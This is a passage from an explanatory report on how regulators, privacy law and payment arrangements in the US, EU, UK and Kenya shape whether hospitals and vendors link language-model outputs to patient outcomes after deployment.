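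The most important question for patient outcomes is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release, a phrase the consultancy Innolitics highlights in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but monitoring only the text of the answers would not address the uncertainty about benefits and risks to patients. Companies would also need to plan to monitor large numbers of patients, since even the Kenyan trial was too small to settle whether its tool helped them.

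The FDA also asked how a device maker should detect changes to another company's model, for example through a contract with that company or technical controls. Under one proposal, AI laboratories could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, and device makers could refer to that information in their applications. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own.

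Comments closed on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. Formal policy could still take months or years. After a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years.

A pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets selected companies collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant is Limbic, which made the therapy app described earlier. Limbic now also offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Therapy is a good setting for collecting outcome data, though the results would be hard to interpret without a comparison group.

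### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess such software before it goes on sale. Software that only stores or transmits records is generally not a device.

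Article 83 requires every manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious public health threat. They must also watch for significant rises in less serious incidents. They must write a periodic safety update report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes.

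These reports must include sales volumes, an estimate of the number and characteristics of people using the device, and, where practicable, how often they use it. MAUDE does not contain this information.

The EU also comes closest to requiring evidence about patient outcomes. Manufacturers must keep updating their clinical evidence, normally by following patients after release, which the regulation calls post-market clinical follow-up. A manufacturer that does no follow-up must justify that. The regulation defines clinical benefit partly through a "meaningful, measurable, patient-relevant clinical outcome", but the definition also includes better diagnosis or management of patients. A manufacturer that claims only more accurate diagnoses can therefore concentrate on accuracy. It would need evidence of fewer admissions or deaths only if it claimed them.

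The second set of duties comes from the AI Act. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers most decision support. Article 72 will require the provider to collect data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies with the Act, for example on accuracy and human oversight. The article does not require the provider to show that patients benefit. Manufacturers can make this monitoring part of the surveillance they already do under the device rules.

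The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028. Under either date, Article 72 does not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed removing devices from the part of the Act that applies its high-risk duties to them directly.

The Act will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which could help link outputs to patient outcomes. Six months would be long enough to investigate many falls and readmissions, but too short for a missed cancer discovered two years later.

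### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has its own device regulations, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's. New surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, generally within 15 days, and review their safety data at set intervals. As in the EU, they must collect information on safety and performance, but the rules do not require anyone to compare patients with and without the tool.

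AI scribes have a different regulatory status in Britain from their usual one in the United States. In April 2025, NHS England advised hospitals that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. It expects suppliers to register such products in at least class I, the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers generally assess their own products.

In Britain, the manufacturer could therefore have to report the false note about furosemide. The patient's four days in hospital would probably count as serious harm, and the rules cover harm that a device causes indirectly. But the duty would start only once the manufacturer learned that the note might have contributed to the hospital stay. With the recording deleted, the hospital might never suspect the scribe.

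The NHS also has two clinical safety standards for health software, whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that introduces the product. Both must name a clinical safety officer, list the ways the software could harm patients and document how they have reduced each risk. A good list of hazards would include an outdated medication list. A hospital could use these hazards to decide which patient outcomes to track, but the standards do not require it to measure them.

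### Health IT certification in the United States

American record systems must meet a separate set of federal rules to earn government certification. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use certified software because they need it to avoid Medicare payment cuts. Since January 2025 the rules have covered predictive decision support, defined broadly enough to include a language model that makes recommendations.

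When the rule took effect, developers had to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied as part of a certified system. These included the data used to develop the tool, its test results and how the developer checked it over time. Another item was a reference to any study of whether the tool had reduced deaths, illness or time in hospital.

This was a rare mention of patient outcomes in the rules, but it concerned only disclosure. A developer did not have to do such a study, and its software could show that the information was unavailable. The rule also did not apply to a separate product that a hospital bought from another company and connected itself. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. If they are removed, a hospital that wants the same information would have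 to ask for it in its contract.

### Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 22,000 American health care organisations, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. Unlike device law, the guidance is addressed to hospitals and applies to AI tools whether or not they are devices, so it covers scribes and chat tools that the FDA does not regulate.

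The guidance has seven parts, including governance, staff training, bias checks and quality monitoring after a tool goes into use. It recommends that hospitals monitor tools more closely when they are nearer to decisions about patients. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body, such as a patient safety organisation. The two groups said that detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

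This guidance is about process. A hospital could follow it by reviewing a sample of notes every month and keeping minutes of staff meetings about the results. The guidance also gives a motivated hospital a reason to follow patients, but it does not require hospitals to compare patient outcomes for accreditation.

The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rules | Main duty after release | What it covers |
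|---|---|---|
| FDA, excluded software | None under device law | Nothing |
| FDA, devices | Report serious harms and some malfunctions; test planned changes | Individual harms and output performance |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Continuous surveillance and clinical follow-up | Safety and performance; patient outcomes where the manufacturer claims them |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance monitoring, not yet in force for devices | Output performance and compliance |
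| British device regulations | Surveillance plan, incident reports and periodic reviews | Safety and performance |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Hazard list and safety case | Process |
| US health IT certification, as of January 2025 | Disclosure of how the developer tests and maintains the tool | Process, with outcome studies only if they exist |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary monitoring and event reporting by hospitals | Process |

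### Should regulators demand more?

Many researchers want stronger requirements after release. Price describes calls for standard performance reports, broken down by type of patient, and one proposal to require clinical validation of devices already on the market. Part of the argument is that a drug has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a model may work less well with different patients or staff, or after an update. Tests before release cannot cover all of these conditions. Price also argues that hospitals gain little from sharing bad results, so voluntary monitoring will leave gaps.

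Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience they don't always do. Groups representing doctors and hospitals have also asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

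Developers are probably the right party to monitor output performance, because they know the model and can test it once for everyone. The argument for making them monitor patient outcomes is weaker, because they usually do not know what happened after the visit. A duty on developers alone would therefore produce more tests of the model's text, unless hospitals also had to supply outcome data within the limits of privacy law.

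Others fear that broad duties would delay useful products and raise their price. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy group that favours lighter regulation, warns of higher costs in cases where a model's answers vary without endangering anyone. It also argues that expensive monitoring would give rich hospitals a further advantage over poor ones. Supporters of monitoring also accept that it costs money. Price quotes the World Health Organization's view that following real-world data would need "significant investment" in collecting and labelling it.

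Paragon would limit extra surveillance to devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. For some of these devices, the manufacturer would periodically rerun the tests from its original application, less and less often if the results stay stable. For others, hospitals would pool summary data on errors and bad outcomes.

Rerunning old tests takes little work and would catch an update that made a model worse. But it would miss a change in medical practice, because the stored cases would still have the old answers marked as correct. Pooled data on bad outcomes would be more useful than these tests, as long as hospitals also counted how many patients the tool had affected and had a similar group for comparison.

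The FDA has recently moved towards lighter rules for decision support. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said the 2022 guidance held back innovation. When the agency replaced it in January 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without first asking for public comment.

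Fears of delay apply most strongly to evidence that regulators require before a product goes on sale. Monitoring after release does not delay access, although its cost may discourage a small company. A stronger objection is that if regulators added heavy duties for devices alone, more companies might design their products to fall outside the legal definition of a device, and more patients would receive care shaped by tools that nobody has to monitor. Friedman says that many companies are keeping to unregulated uses until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Requiring hospitals to monitor every language model that affects care would cover those tools too, but it would be hardest for small hospitals, which may lack the staff and money.

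## Privacy and research-ethics rules on using patient records

A hospital usually does not need its patients' permission to search its own records for evidence of how a language model affects them. The law is stricter when data leave the hospital, when a software vendor wants to use them for its own purposes, or when the project counts as research.

### Quality improvement under HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to health insurers and nearly all hospitals and clinics in the United States. They may use identifiable records without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". The definition of operations in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2018) includes quality improvement and "outcomes evaluation". A hospital can therefore compare the outcomes of patients treated with and without a tool, as long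 as the comparison's primary purpose is not to produce generalizable knowledge (findings that apply beyond the hospital). The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to use only the information it needs.

eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* also allows a hospital to give records to another hospital for that hospital's quality work, but only if both have treated the patient and the records concern that care.

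### Research, and the problem of missing dates

HIPAA has separate rules for research. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes several ways researchers can get records. The table shows the four most relevant to studies of language models.

| Route | What it requires | Can researchers follow a patient over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The patient's signed permission | Yes |
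| Waiver | A board finds that the privacy risk is minimal and that the research is impracticable without the waiver and the records | Yes |
| Limited data set | No names or record numbers, and a signed agreement not to identify or contact anyone | Yes, within one hospital's data, because dates can stay in |
| De-identified data | Nothing further under HIPAA | Rarely |

The usual way to de-identify records is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every part of a date except the year. This makes it very hard to count readmissions, because a patient who left hospital on 3 March and returned on 20 November of the same year would look just like one who returned after a week. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which may allow the records to keep more detail.

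In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, researchers at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, used GPT-4 to write summaries from records that had no names or dates. Experts could still judge the summaries, but without dates, nobody could have told from those records alone how many days passed before a patient returned.

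A hospital can still record whether each patient returned within 30 days if it works this out before removing the dates. It can also give each record a random code and keep the key, so that it can add later outcomes itself. With either method, someone still has to find and delete the names and dates in the text of each draft summary.

### What vendors and AI laboratories may do

Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital is a "business associate", and so is an AI laboratory that handles them for the vendor. Each needs a contract that limits how it uses the records, and generally may not do anything with them that the hospital could not do itself.

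Under two exceptions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the contract may let the vendor use records for its own management and administration, and may let it combine records from several hospitals for analyses related to their operations. The second, called data aggregation, could be valuable for evaluating language models. A vendor with 20 hospital customers could compare readmissions across all of them, with far more patients than a single hospital has. But the law firm Holland & Hart points out that the analysis must serve the hospitals' operations, not the vendor's own purposes.

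A vendor acting as a hospital's business associate can de-identify the records and use them to develop its product only if its contract with the hospital allows it, according to HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*. Once the records are de-identified, HIPAA no longer restricts what the vendor does with them.

### When quality improvement becomes research

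A separate set of US federal rules, the Common Rule, protects people who take part in research. It covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and other research that an institution has formally agreed to put under the rules. An ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most of these studies, and researchers normally need participants' informed consent.

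The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". In guidance that predates the rule's 2018 revision but still reflects the department's thinking, HHS advises institutions to ask four questions in order:

1. Is the project research?
2. Does it involve human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they obtain?
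3. Does it qualify for an exemption?
4. If not, does federal support or the institution's own agreement bring it under the rules?

According to HHS, most quality improvement is not research. In one of its examples, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors have fallen. But a project may be research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to gather scientific evidence about patient outcomes.

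Language models do not fit clearly into either category, because many are already routine software but their effect on patients remains largely untested. The rules can make it easier to use an unproven tool than to test it. Under these rules, a hospital does not need ethics review to give an AI scribe to every doctor if it measures nothing, but it might need review if it introduces the scribe in stages and carefully measures outcomes.

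The institution usually decides whether a project is research. At the University of Michigan, the medical school's IRB office decides, and HIPAA applies either way.

A randomised comparison of two routine tools could count as quality improvement or research, depending on its purpose. Suppose a hospital pays for two tools that draft discharge summaries and wants to keep only one. It randomly assigns them to wards for three months, compares readmissions and cancels the worse tool. The hospital could reasonably call this quality improvement, because it wants the answer for its own purchasing decision. If it instead designed the comparison to show hospitals in general which tool was better, the project would be research, even if patients received the same care.

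The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* treats randomisation, a fixed protocol, commercial funding and a delay in using the results as signs of research. The federal definition of research includes none of these. HHS also says that a plan to publish does not make a project research, though many people believe it does. A hospital can publish an account of its quality work, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it.

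HIPAA and the Common Rule can classify the same project differently. A quality project can count as health care operations under HIPAA if producing generalizable knowledge is only a secondary purpose. The Common Rule has no primary-purpose test, so the project could still need ethics review.

Research does not always need each patient's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an IRB may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research is not practicable without the waiver. A comparison of two tools that only tidy up the wording of summaries would probably qualify, but a waiver would be harder to justify for a tool that advises on drug doses. The rules may soon change. Gill (2026) reports in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS has listed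 a forthcoming revision of the Common Rule.

### Two approvals for the same tool in Kenya

Consent requirements can differ considerably between similar projects, as the two Penda Health studies in Kenya show. The same ethics committee, at Amref Health Africa, approved both under Kenyan rules, and both studies randomised clinical officers, but patients were asked to consent to the study itself only in the second.

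| | 2025 study (Korom and colleagues) | 2026 trial (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of project | Study of a quality improvement rollout | Cluster-randomised trial |
| Patients' consent | Penda's general form, covering follow-up calls and research on records without identifiers | Written consent before the visit, after learning that an AI tool would assist clinicians |
| Officers' consent | Written, for a survey | Written, to take part in the trial |
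| Eligible but without consent | 11,664 of 52,409 visits (22.3%) | 322 of 10,913 patients (3.0%) |
| Safety oversight | Penda's own incident reports and reviews | Independent board, with an early review after 1,000 patients |

According to Korom and colleagues, the committee accepted the general form because Penda was already introducing the tool in stages, so patients received the care they would have had anyway, and because the researchers used routine data without identifiers. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended. The trial, by contrast, added enrolment and follow-up calls to ordinary care. Randomisation alone therefore did not determine what kind of consent patients had to give.

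The low refusal rate in the trial suggests that most patients will agree if asked in person. The rate probably understates their reluctance, because Agweyu and colleagues had already excluded people unwilling to receive follow-up calls. The 22.3% in the earlier study reflects patients' decisions on a general form, so it is not a refusal rate for that study.

### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception under Article 9 applies, and a hospital also needs a general legal basis under Article 6. One exception covers the management of health care services, which could include a hospital's own check on a language model. Others cover the quality and safety of care, and scientific research with suitable safeguards. These exceptions depend largely on national law, so a hospital may need consent to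 compare a model's outputs with patient outcomes in one country but not in another. Explicit consent is also an exception, but the hospital would lose the data of everyone who refused.

Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles records for a hospital is normally a "processor" and may use them only on the hospital's instructions. If the hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the GDPR still applies to the hospital's data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A vendor in that position could have fewer duties, but it would need the hospital to match its logs to patient outcomes.

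Some hospitals keep the language model and its data in-house to protect privacy, as Griot and colleagues did in Brussels. The model's inputs and outputs also then stay with the organisation that holds the patients' records.

The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, should make it easier to combine data from several hospitals. National bodies will issue permits to reuse health records for purposes including research and the evaluation of AI systems. Approved users will analyse anonymised or coded data in secure computer systems, and patients will be able to opt out. But under the timetable adopted in 2025, most of these rules apply only from March 2029. Until then, hospitals have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

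### A comparison of readmissions

A hypothetical American hospital has introduced a model that drafts discharge summaries on half its wards. The hospital wants to know whether patients on those wards are more or less likely to be readmitted within 30 days than patients on the other wards.

For each patient, the hospital needs its own records of the ward, the discharge date, whether the model drafted the summary, and the date of any readmission. Its analysts can use this information without patients' permission as part of health care operations. The hospital probably does not need ethics review if the purpose is to decide whether to keep the tool. A project meant to inform other hospitals is research, so the hospital needs to use one of the research routes and probably go to its IRB.

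The hospital now wants to know whether patients return more often when the draft leaves out a change in medication. The vendor can send the hospital the original drafts if they are still in its logs. The hospital can then match them to readmissions itself, without sharing its readmission data. Alternatively, it could send those data to the vendor and pay it to do the analysis on the hospital's behalf. The vendor may not then use the identifiable records to study its own product unless it has patients' authorisation or another lawful route for research.

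Some of the patients will have been readmitted to a second hospital, which can share the readmission dates because both hospitals have treated those patients. *The Real HIPAA* (2016), from ONC, the federal office for health IT, gives a similar example. A provider reviewing its quality of care may ask a later provider what happened to a former patient, or ask a health information exchange, which passes records between providers.

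But the first hospital does not know which of its patients went to the second. If it sent a list of everyone it had discharged, it would reveal the names of many people the second hospital never treated. A health information exchange that already serves both hospitals could match the records and return only the readmissions.

The first hospital might also want to use the second hospital's patients as a comparison group, perhaps because all its own wards now use the tool. Most of those patients have never been to the first hospital, so the rule on shared patients does not cover them. The second hospital could send a limited data set with admission and discharge dates, which HIPAA allows for operations as well as research. Analysts could calculate the second hospital's own readmission rate, but without names they could not find those patients' admissions elsewhere. ONC notes that hospitals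 in an "organized health care arrangement", a formal joint operation, can share records more widely for quality reviews.

Researchers could also ask consenting patients to request the missing records from other hospitals, though some of the sickest patients might never manage it. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS issued a final rule in November to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their records. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) reports that hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer such requests and must comply by 19 July 2027.

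In the EU, a hospital could carry out the first two steps under the GDPR if national law allowed it, with the vendor acting on the hospital's instructions. For the third step, the second hospital would need its own legal basis for sharing the data. After March 2029, a permit under the European Health Data Space could provide another way to make the comparison.

### Legal limits and institutional caution

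US law prohibits hospitals and vendors from selling identifiable records without patients' authorisation, with limited exceptions. It also prohibits anyone who receives a limited data set from using it to identify people. It does not prohibit a hospital from checking what happened to its own patients, publishing a quality project or randomly choosing which wards get a tool first.

But HIPAA mostly permits sharing without requiring it. The Privacy Rule itself requires disclosure only to patients who ask for their records and to HHS when it investigates compliance. The second hospital in the example could therefore refuse a lawful request because of the cost, competition with the first hospital or fear of a data breach. Some caution is justified, since state laws can be stricter than HIPAA and special federal rules protect records of addiction treatment.

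Researchers in two British studies responded differently to similar privacy duties. In *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, researchers ruled out proprietary models that needed an internet connection, citing the privacy protection that UK law requires. In the other study, London researchers used one of those models, GPT-4, on Microsoft's cloud. They connected to it privately from a secure data environment, after the hospitals' data protection office and Caldicott guardian, who is responsible for patient confidentiality, had approved the data and anonymisation process. The London study suggests that UK law does not rule out every cloud-hosted model, although running a model locally may still be safer.

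Patients have good reasons to want both privacy and safe tools. Linked records can reveal an abortion or a psychiatric admission, and a patient who fears exposure may tell her doctor less. But patients are also harmed if a model leaves medication changes out of discharge summaries and nobody checks whether readmissions have risen. Asking everyone for consent can leave out people who are too ill to answer, and a bad summary may harm them most.

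The simplest comparison of readmissions needs only a few dates and a record of which summaries the model drafted. The benefit to patients seems to justify using that information without individual consent, provided the hospital protects it well. Recordings and full drafts reveal much more about patients, so a hospital that wants to link them to outcomes has a stronger reason to tell patients and let them refuse.

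## Who pays, who is responsible and who is liable

Even where the law allows a hospital to link a model's outputs to patient outcomes, someone has to pay for the work. Companies can sell a language model, and hospitals can buy one, without knowing how it affects patients. Some of them could lose sales or face a lawsuit if they found out.

### What each party gains from knowing patient outcomes

The table gives the usual pattern in the United States, though there are exceptions in every row.

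| Party | Possible gain from outcome data | What it pays for now | What it usually measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Evidence that helps sell its model | Occasional studies, computing credits | Benchmark scores, clinicians' errors, usage |
| Software vendor | An advantage over rivals, if the results are good | Tests that support its claims | Time saved, renewals, customers' revenue |
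| Record-system company | Better products, using many hospitals' records | Pooling and analysing those records | Uptake and accuracy of its own tools |
| Hospital | Safer care, and a sound reason to keep or drop a tool | Licences, training, most of the monitoring | Staff time, burnout, usage, billing |
| Health insurer | Fewer admissions to pay for | Very little | Claims and costs |
| Regulator | Better decisions about which tools to allow | Staff to review applications and reports | Reported harms, output performance |

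Developers mostly test the claims they make about their products. Angus and colleagues expect the maker of a health app to study whether subscribers stay, and the maker of billing software to study whether revenue rises. Neither company has to measure effects on health if the FDA does not review its tool.

In announcing the 2025 Penda study, OpenAI highlights the fall in diagnostic and treatment errors. It calls this an "outcome", but the study counted clinicians' errors, and patients did not clearly do better. A company whose product already sells well on such results has little to gain from a larger trial, which may find no benefit to patients.

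Companies that make medical record systems are in the best position to learn about outcomes. Price describes Epic's Cosmos, which pools records without patients' identities and shows clinicians what happened to similar patients. Only hospitals that share their data can use it. Epic can also use the pooled data to improve its other AI products, and Price sees a problem if one company benefits most from this kind of learning.

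Epic's size also affects its competitors. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) reports that hospital technology chiefs are dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own features made redundant. A small vendor that could lose its customers this way has little reason to pay for a three-year study.

Hospitals have the strongest reason to care about patient outcomes, but they can lose money when outcomes improve. A hospital paid for each admission loses income when a tool keeps patients well, while the insurer saves money. Medicare partly offsets this by tying some payments to 30-day readmission rates.

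The Kenyan trial raises a similar question about who benefits. ReachMD reports that antibiotic spending averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. The confidence interval for the adjusted saving ran from 4 to 25 cents, so even the low end would cover the model's 4-cent cost. But a clinic that sells drugs would lose revenue when its patients buy fewer antibiotics.

Insurers could save the most from fewer admissions, yet they pay nothing for most uses of AI, according to Angus and colleagues. When they do pay, the money does not cover a hospital's full costs. Price adds that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. They may also hesitate to pay for benefits that arrive years later, because the patient may have switched to a competitor by then.

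Hospitals are paid little for better outcomes, so they have tended to buy tools that save staff time. Estiri's commentary *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (National Academy of Medicine, 2026) cites studies of more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes, which found savings of about 20 minutes a day and less burnout. Estiri accepts that the scribes are valuable but describes them as automating a clerical task. Angus and colleagues warn that hospitals could also adopt tools that raise their profit margins while unintentionally harming care.

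### The cost of monitoring one tool

Studies often omit what it costs to run an AI tool, and even more often what it costs to monitor one. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, in which 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported the cost of introducing the tool. They found no estimate of monitoring costs from one hospital that another could safely use.

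The available figures come from single projects. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford needed 115 staff hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, a hospital with 40 AI tools would need 2,300 hours to audit each of them once, which is more than one full-time employee works in a year. Tracking patient outcomes would take additional work.

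Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate a kidney disease tool and fit it into one hospital's workflow. Developing the tool from scratch would have cost more than $215,000. Every hospital that adopts a tool has to validate it again, so ten hospitals spending $90,000 each would together spend about four times the development cost. Neither figure includes a trial that measures patient outcomes, which Angus and colleagues say can cost more than building the tool.

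Costs also continue after installation. Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer says the cost of maintaining clinical AI is "far higher" than expected (Diaz, 2026, in *Mayo AI chief*). Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked in *Scientific American* whether AI would be viable if it improved care but made it 20% more expensive.

Saving staff time does not necessarily pay for monitoring. At three Taiwanese hospitals, a language model that drafted nursing handovers saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run. Wang and Wang point out that a saved hour reduces spending only if the hospital cuts overtime, changes its staffing or treats more patients. If nurses use the time to take a proper break, they benefit, but the hospital has no extra money for monitoring.

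Monitoring can still be worth its cost. UW Health in Wisconsin tracked its AI scribe with dashboards and weekly reviews. After a change to a note template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed, redesigned the template and retrained users. Hospitals use these codes in billing, so UW Health had both a clinical and a financial reason to fix the problem. An error that harmed patients without affecting billing might have gone unnoticed for longer.

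### Four cents for the model, and far more to follow the patient

In the Kenyan trial, the model was cheap compared with the research on its effects. It cost 4 cents per patient, or about $188 for the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool. To measure what happened to both groups, Agweyu and colleagues screened 17,626 people and followed almost 9,700 of them. They scheduled two calls per patient, or about 19,000 calls, not counting repeat attempts. Doctors also reviewed the reported problems, 2,000 visit records and 1,000 red warnings.

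Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each call takes ten minutes and a research assistant costs $6 an hour. Two calls would then cost $2 per patient, 50 times as much as the model. For the 139,000 people in Bilal Mateen's estimate, which Michigan Public reported, calls alone would cost $278,000. The model would cost about $2,800 for the half of patients whose clinicians used it.

A clinic needs outcome research only once for each major version of a tool, so these sums can be spread over many visits. Over five years of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, $278,000 would come to 14 cents a visit. That is more than three times the cost of the model per visit, but much less than the $3.71 spent on each patient's antibiotics. Other clinics could use the result without paying for it.

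### Why nobody takes the job

When hospitals share results, an evaluation can be worth its cost to the health system as a whole but not to the hospital that pays for it. Suppose a study costs $500,000 and its result is worth $50,000 to each of 100 hospitals. The result would be worth $5 million to them together, but a hospital that paid for the study alone would lose $450,000. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the study.

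Price is less worried about this free-riding. He argues that hospitals work out how to use AI well because they want better or more efficient care, and that learning to fit a tool into daily work is cheap compared with developing one. His argument seems right for a better note template or alert setting, which a hospital can try within weeks, but it is less convincing for a trial with thousands of patients, which costs much more and may not benefit the hospital any more.

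Even within one hospital, it is often unclear whose job monitoring is. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found that many professions help to introduce AI, but often none takes on maintaining it. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

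The experts knew that models get worse over time, so ignorance does not explain the neglect. Several described pressure to adopt AI quickly, and one said colleagues who admit the problems add, "I don't want to be left behind."

Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally wanted vendors and hospitals to share the work of monitoring. Several thought hospitals should do more of it because they have the primary duty of care to patients, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for feedback, perhaps through a discount or paid research time. That would help hospitals with costs, but a hospital that received a discount for its feedback might be slower to publish bad results.

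### What smaller hospitals can and cannot do

A small hospital has fewer staff for monitoring and fewer patients to learn from. Suppose 15% of patients are readmitted within 30 days and a hospital wants to know whether a tool lowers this to 13.5%. By the formula given earlier, it needs about 8,500 patients in each group, or 17,000 in total. A hospital group that discharges 100,000 patients a year would reach that total in about two months. A hospital that discharges 2,000 a year would need eight and a half years, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times by then. Both would need longer if they randomised clinicians instead of patients.

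Expertise is also scarce. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. This was probably too strong even then, given what Stanford was doing, but it fairly describes most small hospitals. Evaluation can also take a lot of computing power. Researchers at Yale ran data on a supercomputer for several days to compare six systems that warn of patients' decline.

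Large academic centres cannot monitor a tool for everyone else, because it may behave differently elsewhere. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how their models perform at large academic systems but have "no idea" how they perform at a community care centre in southern Idaho. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of Stanford's own scheme are a challenge for health systems with limited resources.

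A small hospital can still follow IHI's recommendation that every health system set a monitoring schedule, specify which measures it wants reported, and choose thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether to keep the tool. IHI also describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. A small hospital may have to rely on a university or consultant for the data scientist.

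A small hospital can also have a pharmacist check a few dozen notes a month for wrong drugs, and check whether AI was involved whenever it investigates a serious injury. These checks can find an obvious fault but cannot show whether the tool raises or lowers admissions by 10%, so small hospitals depend on larger studies or on pooling their data.

### What hospitals can ask of vendors

Hospital leaders increasingly expect vendors to stay involved after installation. The headline of *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026) makes the point that AI keeps changing. The article gives the views of the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians on what vendors owe hospitals once a tool is live.

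A contract can turn these expectations into duties. For evaluating the model against patient outcomes, the most useful terms would require the vendor to keep original drafts for an agreed period, include patient and visit ID numbers in its logs, and announce each change to the model or prompt. The contract could also state who pays to investigate a drop in performance.

Hospitals also need to plan for a tool's removal. Wang and Wang recommend that contracts cover data export, record retention and the vendor's help during the transition. They describe a Southeast Asian hospital that launched a chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025 because few people used it and other systems did the same job. If a hospital loses access to the logs when it cancels a contract, it can no longer investigate harms that appear later.

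In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Alaap Shah argues that a hospital's contract with an AI vendor does not relieve it of responsibility to its patients. The vendor may agree to cover some of the hospital's legal costs (an indemnity), but a harmed patient can still sue the hospital. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, so they may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

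### Who might be liable for a wrong note

Angus and colleagues note that courts have decided few relevant cases on medical AI. Lawyers therefore rely mainly on older rules about negligence and defective products. In the invented heart failure visit, the patient could argue that her doctor was negligent to sign a note without checking it, and that his colleague should have asked what she was taking before doubling the dose.

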